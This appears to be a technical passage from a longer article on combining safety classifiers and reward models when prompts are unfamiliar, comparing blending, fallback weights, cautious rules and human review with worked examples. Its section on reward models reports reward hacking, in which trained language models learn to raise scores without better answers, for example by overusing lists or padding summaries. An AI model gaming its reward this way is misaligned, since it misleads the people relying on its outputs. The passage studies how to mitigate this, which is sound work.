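Here d is a meaningful distance between the inputs themselves. The upper limit stops trivial edits from moving an input's vector far, and the lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same vector. The lower limit also means that if competence changes by at most L₀ per unit of d, it changes by at most L₀/L₁ per unit of distance between vectors. This bound becomes useless as L₁ approaches zero.

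Liu and colleagues developed SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) to approximate this condition. SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how far each layer of an ordinary network can stretch its input, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. In an ordinary classifier, confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between classes, so an input far from all training data can get a very confident prediction. With a Gaussian process, uncertainty rises with distance from the training data until it reaches a fixed maximum.

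The guarantee that distances are preserved can be weak in a deep network. It applies to networks whose layers each add a correction to their input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, each layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over ten layers with α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 35% or grow to 259% of their original size. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.1% to nearly 5,800%, so inputs that are far apart can still end up almost together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that distances cannot be strictly preserved when the vector has fewer dimensions than the input, and that a very small α pushes the network towards copying its input.

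#### What later tests found

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested SNGP and several related methods on images. Most were good at detecting novel inputs. The harder test was whether their uncertainty scores could separate right predictions from wrong ones as the images became more distorted. The table gives the chance that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5.

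| Source of the uncertainty score | Distorted photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's own probabilities | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Density of hidden states (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.850 | 0.863 |

SNGP was the only method of its kind that generally did better than the ordinary network, though the two performed equally on simulated driving. The density method also used spectral normalisation, but did worse than chance on the driving images. Postels and colleagues argue that an input's position among the hidden states reflects many things other than whether the prediction is correct. They also found that stronger distance preservation did not reliably improve detection or the separation of correct from incorrect predictions, possibly because ordinary distances between images mean little.

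*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) raises the same concern about raw distances, but notes that the network can still learn a space in which distances are more meaningful. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and level with an ensemble. That is more favourable than the results in the table. The review adds that SNGP misses the uncertainty that arises because separate training runs reach different solutions.

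A novelty score is a poor estimate of competence, because a member can be excellent on a kind of input that the operators have never labelled. A high score is a reason to distrust the local record, but it does not indicate which member to prefer instead.

Operators who use a ready-made text encoder usually can't retrain it to preserve distances. They can instead measure distance in two different representations and treat an input as novel if it is far from the labeled inputs in either. This catches novel inputs that only one of the representations places close to labeled ones. If each check wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, the two together wrongly flag up to 10%.

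### Setting a cut-off

#### From the error bound

The error bound gives a natural cut-off for distance. For a given L, the labels support a ranking up to a mean distance of

(estimated gap − sampling half-width) / L

For the coding prompt, with L = 1.04, the cut-off is (0.20 − 0.136)/1.04, or about 0.062. The prompt's neighbours lie at a mean distance of 0.060, so its ranking only just qualifies. Using the shorter honest interval would raise the cut-off to about 0.083.

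Because 1.04 is only a lower limit on L, the cut-off may need to be smaller. At L = 2 it is 0.032.

This rule gives each input its own cut-off. With the same sampling error, a lead of 0.30 would be reliable up to a mean distance of 0.158, while a lead of 0.10 would not be reliable at any distance. More labels also raise the cut-off, to 0.127 for a lead of 0.20 with 200 neighbours in the same proportions.

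#### From a percentile

A more common method sets the threshold using the distances between labelled inputs. For each labelled input, the operators set aside that input and its close rewordings, then measure its mean distance to the 50 nearest labelled inputs that remain. They place the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances, so the false-alarm rate is about 5% for inputs from the same population as the labelled ones.

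The percentile method needs no value for L, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are sound below the threshold. Suppose the mean distances for coding prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.010, which puts the 95th percentile at 0.076. At that distance, with L = 1.04, the total error allowance is 0.215, which exceeds B's lead of 0.20. The cut-off of 0.062 would reject more than 40% of familiar coding prompts, because their labels barely support the ranking even at ordinary distances.

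A percentile shows whether an input is unusual, but even a typical input can have too few labels nearby to rank the members. The error bound shows whether the evidence is strong enough to rank them.

Using a single percentile for the whole labelled set can also concentrate false alarms in one group. If coding prompts lie further apart than ordinary ones, all 100 of the flagged prompts in a set of 2,000 could be about coding, a quarter of the coding prompts. Falling back to A would reduce accuracy by 20 points on those 100 prompts, or one point overall. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this. With 400 labelled coding prompts, that group's false-alarm rate would be accurate to about 2 percentage points.

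Most alarms will be false if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are novel, and the threshold flags 80% of the novel prompts and 5% of the familiar ones. It then flags 80 novel prompts and 495 familiar ones, so only 14% of the alarms are correct. False alarms matter more if a person reviews each one than if they only change the weights. The 80% is also a guess, because we cannot tell from labelled inputs how many novel ones a threshold will miss.

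### Blending local and pooled records

Operators can avoid a sharp cut-off by shrinking each member's local accuracy towards its pooled accuracy. With N effective neighbours and a prior count of n₀, the blended estimate is

(N × local accuracy + n₀ × pooled accuracy) / (N + n₀)

The prior count works like a set of imaginary labels on which the member performed as well as it did overall. The table uses a prior count of 50 and the local and pooled accuracies from the running example. The last column is the combined probability of harm for the disputed coding prompt. The system blocks the prompt if this probability is above 0.50.

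| Effective neighbours | A | B | B's weight | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.740 | 0.890 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 12.5 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

B is ahead with 50 effective neighbours, but the order returns to the pooled one when the number of effective neighbours, N, falls below 12.5, as it does with two. The formula needs kernel mass for N, because the plain count of neighbours would be 50 for every input and the blend would never change with distance.

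Blending can make decisions worse even on familiar inputs. Without it, the system blocks the disputed prompt at a combined probability of 0.56. With 50 effective neighbours and a prior count of 50, the system lets the prompt through, although the labels favour B. To block it, the operators would need a prior count below 40 or more than about 63 effective neighbours.

The size of the prior count should depend on how much a member's competence varies. If competence differs between neighbourhoods with variance v around a pooled accuracy c, a standard model of varying success rates, the beta distribution, gives

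n₀ = c(1 − c)/v − 1

A's accuracy is 95% on ordinary prompts and 70% on coding, a variance of 0.01, so its prior count is 8. B's accuracy varies only between 83.75% and 90%, so its prior count is 203. With 50 effective neighbours, A's estimate is 0.73 and B's is 0.86. B's weight is then 0.65, and the system blocks the prompt. With two effective neighbours, A's estimate is again slightly higher. The prior counts are probably too high, because they leave out variation among ordinary prompts and among coding prompts.

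Liu and colleagues derive a similar blend for predictions. If x has some probability of coming from the familiar population, the safest prediction is

P(familiar) × the model's prediction + P(novel) × a uniform prediction

A uniform prediction minimises the worst possible loss when nothing is known about the novel input. In the shrinkage formula, N/(N + n₀) corresponds to P(familiar) and falls from 0.50 with 50 effective neighbours to 0.04 with two. The formula falls back on pooled accuracy instead of a uniform prediction, though operators could choose another fallback. Liu and colleagues note that a uniform prediction may be too cautious if the novel input resembles a known class.

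#### Gaussian processes and the prior mean

A Gaussian process produces this kind of blend by making an explicit assumption about smoothness. It models the competence gap as a random function whose values at two inputs become less correlated as the inputs get further apart. Before any local labels are collected, its best estimate of the gap is the prior mean, and the pooled gap of −0.05 is a natural choice for that mean.

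Suppose the gap has a prior standard deviation of 0.125, about the spread between ordinary and coding prompts, and the correlation is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) with ℓ = 0.10. If B leads by 0.20 on 50 labels at one point, the estimate for a prompt 0.06 away is 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.085. For a prompt 0.30 away, the estimate is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.125, both almost exactly what they were before the labels. At that distance, the process returns to the pooled ranking, and the nearly unchanged standard deviation shows that the labels provide almost no information about the new prompt.

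The length ℓ has much the same role as L, so labels can't confirm its value in areas that have none.

#### Bayesian hierarchical stacking

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) estimates from the data how much to blend. Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best score on data left out of training. The hierarchical version gives each group its own weights but assumes they come from a bell curve around a shared mean. It estimates the width of that curve separately for each model, much as A and B needed different prior counts.

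For one model in one group, the result on a log-odds scale is approximately

(local weight/λ² + shared mean/σ²) / (1/λ² + 1/σ²)

where λ is the sampling error of the local weight and σ is how much the model's weight varies between groups. With n labels in the group, λ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so larger groups stay closer to their own record.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on polls for the 2016 US presidential election, combining eight forecasting models with weights that could differ between states. Weights fitted separately for each state did worst, whether the state had few polls or many. The hierarchical weights did about as well as a single national set in states with fewer than 15 polls, and better in the others. States with the fewest polls had weights closest to the national mean.

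A survey of 3,020 residents in Bangladesh shows why separate weights are risky. The models predicted whether households with arsenic in their wells would switch to a neighbour's well. Only 7% of respondents had at least a high school education, so that group's weights depended largely on chance. Without shrinkage, nearly all the weights were close to 0 or 1. The hierarchical weights gave the best predictions and the most accurate probabilities, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

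Yao and colleagues' method requires overlap, although they describe it as immune to covariate shift. For a group with no labels, it can produce only the shared mean or an estimate from groups that the operators have declared similar. It also assumes that the new group resembles the others. If competence on Spanish prompts is unlike anything in the labelled set, shrinking towards the average of the known groups will not reveal the difference.

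### ProxRouter

Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025), in *ProxRouter*, apply blending to the choice of a language model. Their router averages each model's record over clusters of labelled queries, or over individual neighbours, with weights

wᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(−dᵢ/τ)

A cluster's prior weight pᵢ is larger if the cluster has many queries and they lie close together, since its average should then be less noisy. Neighbours all have equal prior weights. With a large τ, the router uses the prior weights, and with a τ near zero, it uses only the nearest cluster. It treats every query the same way, so it needs no novelty detector.

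Patel and colleagues tested it with 14 language models and ten data sets, leaving some tasks out of the labelled data. In the test with nearest neighbours, about 25 labelled queries from the left-out tasks remained. The scores, out of 100, summarise accuracy across a range of costs.

| Left-out tasks | Method | Standard router | ProxRouter | Router with labels for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
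| Everyday situations, medicine | Clusters | 70.68 | 74.88 | 78.36 |
| Logic, common sense | Clusters | 63.39 | 66.18 | 67.25 |
| Mathematics | Nearest neighbours | 38.55 | 46.64 | 60.77 |

Scores on familiar tasks changed by less than 0.6 points. On the left-out tasks, ProxRouter recovered 55% and 72% of what the cluster router had lost because of the missing labels, but only 36% for mathematics. Patel and colleagues found that the best models for mathematics overlapped least with the best models for the familiar tasks. A small model specialised in mathematics solved 77% of one set of problems, while the largest general model solved 41%. Novelty does the most damage when it changes which model is best, and this change can't be detected from a distance measure.

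The mathematics result also shows the benefit of giving closer labels more weight. The standard router averaged 100 neighbours equally. Only 25 labels were relevant, so at least 75 of the neighbours came from other tasks and counted just as much, however close the relevant ones were.

#### What the formula leaves out

ProxRouter does not fully account for absolute distance, because its weights depend on distance only through the differences between clusters. Adding 0.40 to every dᵢ multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to one. With Patel and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.05 and equal prior weights, clusters at 0.10 and 0.30 get weights in a ratio of 55 to 1, and so do clusters at 0.70 and 0.90, although both are far away. The blend becomes broad only if the clusters are about equally distant, which is common for outliers but not guaranteed.

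In an independent test, Torti and colleagues compared the cluster version with always using the best single model on held-out families, and the results were mixed.

| Average score on held-out families | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| ProxRouter, semantic embedding | 0.6764 | 0.7483 |
| ProxRouter, hidden states | 0.6984 | 0.7764 |

ProxRouter beat the fixed choice on both collections with hidden states, but with the semantic embedding it won on one and lost on the other. These scores include a penalty for cost, so they don't show that the router picked more accurate models. The results suggest that blending helps most when the representation already finds relevant labels. If the nearest clusters are misleading, giving them more weight can make the result worse than ignoring the query.

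### Switching or blending

A hard switch uses local weights inside a cut-off and fallback weights outside it. It is easy to explain and audit, and each alarm gives the operators a record of where labels are missing. The drawback is that the combined probability jumps at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.062, the disputed coding prompt gets a combined probability of 0.56 if its neighbours lie at a mean distance of 0.061, and 0.42 at 0.063, so a trivial rewording could decide whether it passes. Patel and colleagues make the same objection to routers that use only the nearest cluster.

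Blending removes the jump in the weights. With a bandwidth of 0.05 and a prior count of 50, the same change in distance alters B's weight by about 0.003. But the system still has to block the prompt or let it through, so a small edit can reverse the verdict for prompts that score near the 0.50 threshold. If the system follows a single member instead of combining scores, blending itself becomes a hard switch, at 12.5 effective neighbours in the example.

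Hard switching suits systems that can refuse a question. In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) tested routers that send questions about law, finance and healthcare to the right model and reject everything else. The best compromise between accuracy and speed was a small text classifier with a novelty check, which was right 88% of the time and took less than 4 milliseconds. Partial rejection would make no sense in this system, because none of its models covers other subjects.

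Blending is the better default for the weights because an ensemble of safety classifiers has to return a verdict on every prompt, and its evidence usually weakens gradually with distance from the checked inputs. The election and routing results support blending over purely local weights, but none of these studies tested safety classifiers or compared blending directly with a cut-off based on the error bound.

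Blending can't help if every member is unreliable on the new input, because any mixture of their scores will be unreliable too. Operators can add a hard limit for that case, such as sending a prompt to a person if it has fewer than two effective neighbours and the members disagree. At that point in the example, the local record makes up only 4% of the blended estimate, so the limit discards very little local evidence. The limit won't catch novel prompts on which the members agree and are all wrong.

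## Choosing fallback weights

When local weights no longer apply, the operators still need a rule for combining the members' scores. The examples so far use pooled weights as the fallback, but other rules are possible and can lead to different decisions on the same prompt.

### Five rules and what they assume

The table uses the disputed coding prompt from the running example. A gives it a 0.20 probability of harm and B gives it 0.70, which local weights combine into a score of 0.56.

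| Rule | What it assumes about the new input | Loss it guards against | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Nothing is known that favours one member | Trusting a member because of an irrelevant record | 0.45 |
| Pooled weights | The members' overall records carry over | Ignoring a real difference in general skill | 0.42 |
| Minimum weights | Each member may be as weak as on its worst known kind of input | Relying on a member with a serious weak spot | 0.53 |
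| Most cautious score | The most alarmed member may be right, and a miss costs far more than a false alarm | Letting harm through, or rewarding a bad response | 0.70 |
| Handing the case to a person | A person judges better and has time to do so | Automatic errors in general | None |

At a threshold of 0.50, minimum weights and the most cautious score both block the prompt, as local weights do. Uniform and pooled weights let it through.

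Minimum weights use each member's lowest measured competence, which is 70% for A (on coding prompts) and 83.75% for B (on ordinary prompts). The log-odds rule gives A a weight of 0.85 and B a weight of 1.64, so B gets 66% of the total weight.

This rule is easy to confuse with taking the most cautious score, which for reward models is the lowest reward. Minimum weights apply caution to the members, while taking the most cautious score applies it to the input. If A had given the prompt 0.70 and B had given it 0.20, minimum weights would still favour B and produce a combined score of 0.37, whereas the most cautious score would still be 0.70.

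If the system follows the member with more weight, minimum weights make it follow B, which is right on 85% of the labelled prompts and on at least 83.75% of each kind. Pooled weights make it follow A, which is right on 90% overall but only 70% of coding prompts. Minimum weights therefore lower overall accuracy by 5 points but raise the worst-case accuracy across the two kinds by almost 14.

Weights based on each member's worst record have two weaknesses. A does worst on coding prompts and B on ordinary ones, so the weights rely on a pair of competences that no real group of prompts has. A member's worst record also partly reflects bad luck. A member with a competence of 0.90 everywhere, measured on ten groups of 50 labels each, will have a worst record of about 0.83 on average. Operators should measure every member on the same groups and leave out groups with few labels.

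### The case for uniform weights

If the operators know nothing that distinguishes the members on a new input, swapping the members' names should not change the weights. Only equal weights meet that condition. They also have the lowest expected loss if every ranking of the members is equally likely and the loss is convex in the weights, as squared error is. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives a related condition for combining forecasts and considers equal expected performance a plausible default under uncertainty.

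With two members, another argument doesn't require assigning probabilities to the rankings. Suppose that one member's stated probability of harm is correct, but nobody knows which. If the system blocks the prompt and the lower score was right, its regret, meaning the loss compared with the better decision, is proportional to 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. If it lets the prompt through and the higher score was right, the regret is proportional to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Letting the prompt through therefore has the smaller worst-case regret. At any threshold, this reasoning gives the same decision as uniform weights, because both depend only on whether the midpoint of the two scores is above or below the threshold.

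But symmetry depends on what counts as one member. If the operators add a near-copy of A, uniform weights give A's opinion two of the three votes, and the score falls from 0.45 to 0.37. Giving each model family one vote would fix this case, though Kohli's judges shared many errors across families.

#### The forecast-combination puzzle

In economics, Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 that forecasters weight each forecast by its past accuracy. In theory the best weights can never do worse than equal ones, but in practice a plain average has often beaten weights estimated from data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast-combination puzzle in 2004. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) finds the same pattern in early surveys, forecasting competitions and recent comparisons.

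Most explanations blame the error in the estimated weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂, and let w* be the weight on the first that minimises the variance of the combined error. Using some other weight w adds

(w − w*)² × Var(e₁ − e₂)

to that variance. Equal weights therefore cost (0.5 − w*)² × Var(e₁ − e₂). A weight ŵ estimated from past data, if it is right on average, costs Var(ŵ) × Var(e₁ − e₂). *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives this second term as the reason that estimated weights so often lose, and credits the explanation to Claeskens and colleagues (2016). Estimated weights win only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between the ideal weight and one half.

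The same comparison is a rough guide for the running example, although the log-odds rule does not minimise variance. B's local weight of 0.72 is 0.22 from one half, and its standard error with 50 labels is about 0.08, so local weights are clearly worth estimating in this case. The standard error would equal that 0.22 difference with about six labels, which is close to DESlib's default neighbourhood of seven.

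One reason to replace pooled weights with uniform ones is that the members' relative skill may differ on a novel input. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists a similar problem, structural breaks in the data-generating process, among the causes of unstable weights. Estimation error is not a reason to switch, because pooled weights have very little of it. B's pooled weight of 0.44 is 0.06 below one half, with a standard error of about 0.01.

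In this ensemble, the choice between uniform and pooled weights matters little because they differ by only 0.06. The ideal weight for B varies more than that: it is 0.36 on ordinary prompts and 0.72 on coding prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in the labelled mix. Torti and colleagues' results on held-out families suggest that the case for pooled weights is stronger when one member is much better in general.

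*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard accuracy tests cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because variation in the underlying models can hide even large effects of the weights. If so, some of the missing gains from estimating weights may be real but undetected, though they would still be hard to rely on. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two kinds of forecast beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

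Estimated weights can succeed when there are enough examples. The 2022 review describes FFORMA, which weights nine forecasting models using 42 features of each series. It came second in a competition with 100,000 series. Its weights depend on the input, but it had far more data than most operators of reward models or safety classifiers have for a new kind of prompt.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error if and only if every row of the covariance matrix of the members' errors has the same sum. With two members, this requires equal variances. With three, a less accurate member can deserve an equal weight if the other two tend to make the same errors. For example, if the variances are 1, 1 and 1.5, and the only covariance is 0.5 between the first two members, every row adds up to 1.5.

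Feng and colleagues also blend equal and estimated weights, choosing the proportions on validation data. They tested the blend on forecasts of US stock returns from 13 predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, the blend was almost entirely equal weights, and it could beat the historical average even when neither set of weights did so alone. At 12 and 24 months, estimated weights did better. The matrix of errors must come from labelled data, so the condition can only be assumed for a novel input.

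### The case for caution

A language model trained on reward scores can learn to raise its score without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. When the scores of several reward models are averaged, one model that overrates certain responses is enough to allow this, because the average includes part of its error. The lowest score includes the error only if every model makes it.

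Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining k reward models:

- **Mean:** (1/k) × Σ rᵢ
- **Lowest score:** min rᵢ
- **Mean with a penalty for disagreement:** mean − λ × variance of the rᵢ

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five members, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In place of human judges, a larger "gold" reward model labelled the training data and later measured the true quality of the responses. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

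With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious rule led to a fall in true quality, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three rules still ended ahead of a typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the result.

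The disagreement penalty is milder than taking the most cautious score. For harm scores, the operators would add the variance instead of subtracting it. A and B's scores for the disputed prompt have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.0625. With λ = 0.5, one of the settings Coste and colleagues used, the combined score is 0.48 and the prompt passes. The system would block it only if λ were above 0.8.

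#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models with further seeds. This let them compare ensembles built from the same language model with ensembles built from different ones.

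On a summarisation task, an ensemble whose members had separate early training chose responses that beat the original model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared early training and 85.3% for the average single model.

The choice of rule mattered less. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the lowest score performed worse overall than the alternatives. These results may differ from Coste and colleagues' because Eisenstein and colleagues selected less strongly, choosing among at most 64 responses instead of 12,500. They also used human labels without deliberately added errors.

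Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All the ensemble members gave these habits high scores, so neither averaging the scores nor taking the lowest could have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the training had moved responses into areas where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way. A fallback rule for novel inputs has to work in such areas.

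#### What caution costs

The most cautious score raises an alarm if any member does. Three independent classifiers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts together flag

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

and ten would flag 40%. Shared errors reduce the number of false alarms, but for the same reason the extra members also catch fewer harmful prompts that the first one missed. In the running example, B is wrong on 260 of the 1,600 ordinary prompts. If all of those mistakes are false alarms, the rule blocks at least 260 harmless prompts, whatever A's scores are.

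The lowest of several noisy reward model scores is too low on average. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 points below the true value. This doesn't affect the ranking if every response loses the same amount. But if the members' errors on an unfamiliar response have a standard deviation of 3, that response loses 3.49 points on average, so it has to be 2.3 points better than a familiar response to get the same average score. Using the lowest score therefore discourages responses that exploit the members' errors, but it also discourages good, unusual answers.

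Using the lowest score also requires the models to share a common scale. Comparisons between two responses determine only the difference between their scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit its training data equally well. If A's scores are all 10 points higher than B's as a result, the lowest score is always B's and A has no influence. The mean still ranks the responses to that prompt correctly, because the constant raises them all equally. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero. Probabilities of harm are nominally on the same scale, but one classifier may still give consistently higher probabilities than another.

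Lowering the threshold is a more direct way to be cautious. If missing one harmful prompt is as bad as wrongly blocking k harmless ones, the system should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k = 2, the threshold is 0.33, and every rule in the first table blocks the disputed prompt. This approach makes the trade-off explicit, whereas using the most cautious score makes the system stricter each time the operators add a member. But it depends on accurate combined probabilities, which nobody can check on unlabeled inputs.

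### BayesianPRM: learned weights with a cautious tilt

BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues' method for process reward models, learns weights for each input and then shifts them towards the members with lower scores. The learned weights deal with errors from limited training data, and the shift corrects for the overestimates that arise when a weaker language model takes over.

The ensemble has 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head contains a fixed random component, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. Another network takes the shared model's hidden state and all the heads' scores and outputs a weight for each head.

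#### The pull towards uniform weights

The training data give the number K of correct answers among N = 16 attempts to finish each partial solution. If head m predicts a success probability of r_m, its fit to that result is

ℓ_m = K ln r_m + (N − K) ln(1 − r_m)

The weighting network learns weights α_m that maximise

Σ α_m ℓ_m − β₁ × Σ α_m ln(M α_m)

where M is the number of heads. The second sum is zero for uniform weights and grows as the weights become more unequal. For a single partial solution with a known result, the best weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_m/β₁).

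Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed, and two heads predicted 0.75 and 0.60. With β₁ = 1, the better head gets 69% of the weight. It gets 52% with β₁ = 10 and nearly all of the weight with β₁ = 0.05, the value Qiao and colleagues use. On a new input, the weighting network does not have K and must use patterns across similar inputs, so its weights are less extreme than in this calculation. In a test with five heads, one head tended to get most of the weight at β₁ = 0.01, while the weights stayed almost even at 0.1.

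The weighting network trains on the 20% of the data that the heads have not seen, so that it does not overrate them.

This method starts from uniform weights but does not return to them on inputs unlike the training data. The penalty acts during training with the same strength everywhere, so the network can still output confident weights on such inputs.

#### The tilt towards lower rewards

The second step multiplies each learned weight by exp(−r_m/β₂) and rescales the weights to add up to one. The new weights are the best compromise between a low expected reward and staying close to the learned weights. A smaller temperature β₂ shifts them further toward low reward. This step needs no labels or further training because it uses only the scores for the current input.

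For harm scores, the sign reverses, so higher scores gain weight. In the running example, the ratio of B's weight to A's is multiplied by exp(0.50/β₂). The table shows the combined harm score for three sets of starting weights.

| Tilt temperature | From local weights | From uniform weights | From pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
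| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the system blocks the prompt from any of the three starting points. At 0.05, the setting Qiao and colleagues use, the tilt is practically the same as taking the most cautious score, because A and B are so far apart. For two scores that differ by 0.02, the same setting would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An operator who borrows the method therefore has to choose a temperature that suits the usual spread of the members' scores.

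#### What each step adds

Qiao and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers to questions about images, many of them mathematical. The accuracies below are averages over four test sets.

| Scoring rule | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Single process reward model | 54.96 |
| Uniform average of the heads | 55.35 |
| Learned weights without the tilt | 55.74 |
| Tilt from uniform weights | 55.87 |
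| Learned weights and tilt | 56.50 |

Each step adds about half a point to the uniform average, and the two together add 1.15 points. Results on a single test set varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs, so the total gain is more certain than the gain from either step. The chosen settings did best or nearly best on these same test sets, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

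Poor settings removed most of the benefit. With β₁ at 0.001 and 0.1, accuracy was 55.37% and 55.64% respectively, lower than with no learned weights. The best temperature for the tilt differed between test sets.

The scores improved more than the choices did. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates, fell from 0.209 with the single reward model to 0.173. A version that counts only overestimates fell from 0.195 to 0.148. Removing either step made the scores less accurate on the one test set where Qiao and colleagues checked this. They did not report these measures for the plain uniform average, so the tables do not show how much of the improvement came from using an ensemble at all.

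Training the weighting network on labels from the language model that would be used in practice helped further, lowering the Brier score to 0.123. Accuracy in choosing answers rose only from 56.50% to 56.75%, because errors that affect all 16 answers alike do not change which one ranks first.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the tilt only lowers scores, so it works best when the main problem is overestimation. If the members underrate good responses, the tilt makes the error worse. Like any reweighting, it also cannot correct the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

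### Robust Satisficing Ensemble: fixed weights that degrade slowly

Pooled weights are chosen for the labelled mix of inputs, and minimum weights are based on each member's worst case separately. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) chooses one fixed set of weights according to how the whole combination behaves as the mix changes.

The operators first set a target τ for the expected loss, somewhat above what the ensemble can achieve on the labelled mix. The fragility of a set of weights w is the smallest κ for which

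loss of w on mix q ≤ τ + κ × D(q, labelled mix)

for every possible mix of labels q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility.

Suppose 10% of labelled prompts are unsafe, and the operators compare two sets of weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, the loss here is the error rate, though Cetinkaya and colleagues use a squared error on the probabilities. With a target of 10%, the figures are:

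| | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on safe prompts | 4% | 8% |
| Errors on unsafe prompts | 40% | 15% |
| Errors on the labelled mix | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Errors if half the prompts are unsafe | 22% | 11.5% |
| Fragility | 0.33 | 0.03 |

An operator who wants to minimise errors on the labelled mix would choose the first set. The second set's error rate is 1.1 points higher on that mix, but 10.5 points lower than the first set's if half of the prompts become unsafe.

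The algorithm finds the mix of labels that raises the loss most relative to its distance from the labelled mix. It does this by multiplying each label's share by exp(loss on that label/κ), the same kind of exponential tilt as in BayesianPRM, but applied to labels instead of members. It then finds better weights for this mix and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing.

The theory covers only label shift. It gives no guarantee for prompts in a new language or about a new subject, where the members' error rates on safe and unsafe prompts could both be different.

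Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method with eight language models as members. In the most severe test, every input came from the class that was hardest for the models.

| Accuracy, % | Film reviews, five ratings | Questions, six types |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 25.1 | 61.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 24.5 | 62.1 |
| Best other robust method | 32.5 | 69.9 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 36.3 | 72.0 |

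Weights based on overall accuracy did no better than uniform ones, while weights chosen for robustness gained 10 or 11 points. The ensemble still misclassified nearly two-thirds of the film reviews. The test also suits the method well because it changes only the proportions of the labels.

Gains were smaller on two natural shifts. The first was in online comments labelled for toxicity, the task closest to a safety classifier's. Accuracy for the worst-served demographic group was 59.7%, compared with 57.7% for the next best method, and overall accuracy was 72.1%, half a point above the best single model. The second was in news headlines from later years, where the gain over the next best method was 0.4 points.

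On the film reviews, a looser target τ improved accuracy under severe shift up to a point but lowered it on the original mix. The method does account for errors that members share, so near-copies distort it less than they distort a uniform average. Adding highly correlated members left its average accuracy on the question task unchanged at 74.1%.

### Handing the case to a person

A human reviewer can use information that is not available to any of the members, but review is slow. With the novelty threshold from the earlier example, 575 of every 10,000 prompts trigger an alarm. If the members disagree on 28% of those, as they do on the neighbours of the coding prompt, reviewing only the disagreements leaves 161 cases. At three minutes each, they take about eight hours. If the automatic fallback would be wrong on 40% of those cases and the reviewer on 10%, review would prevent about 48 errors.

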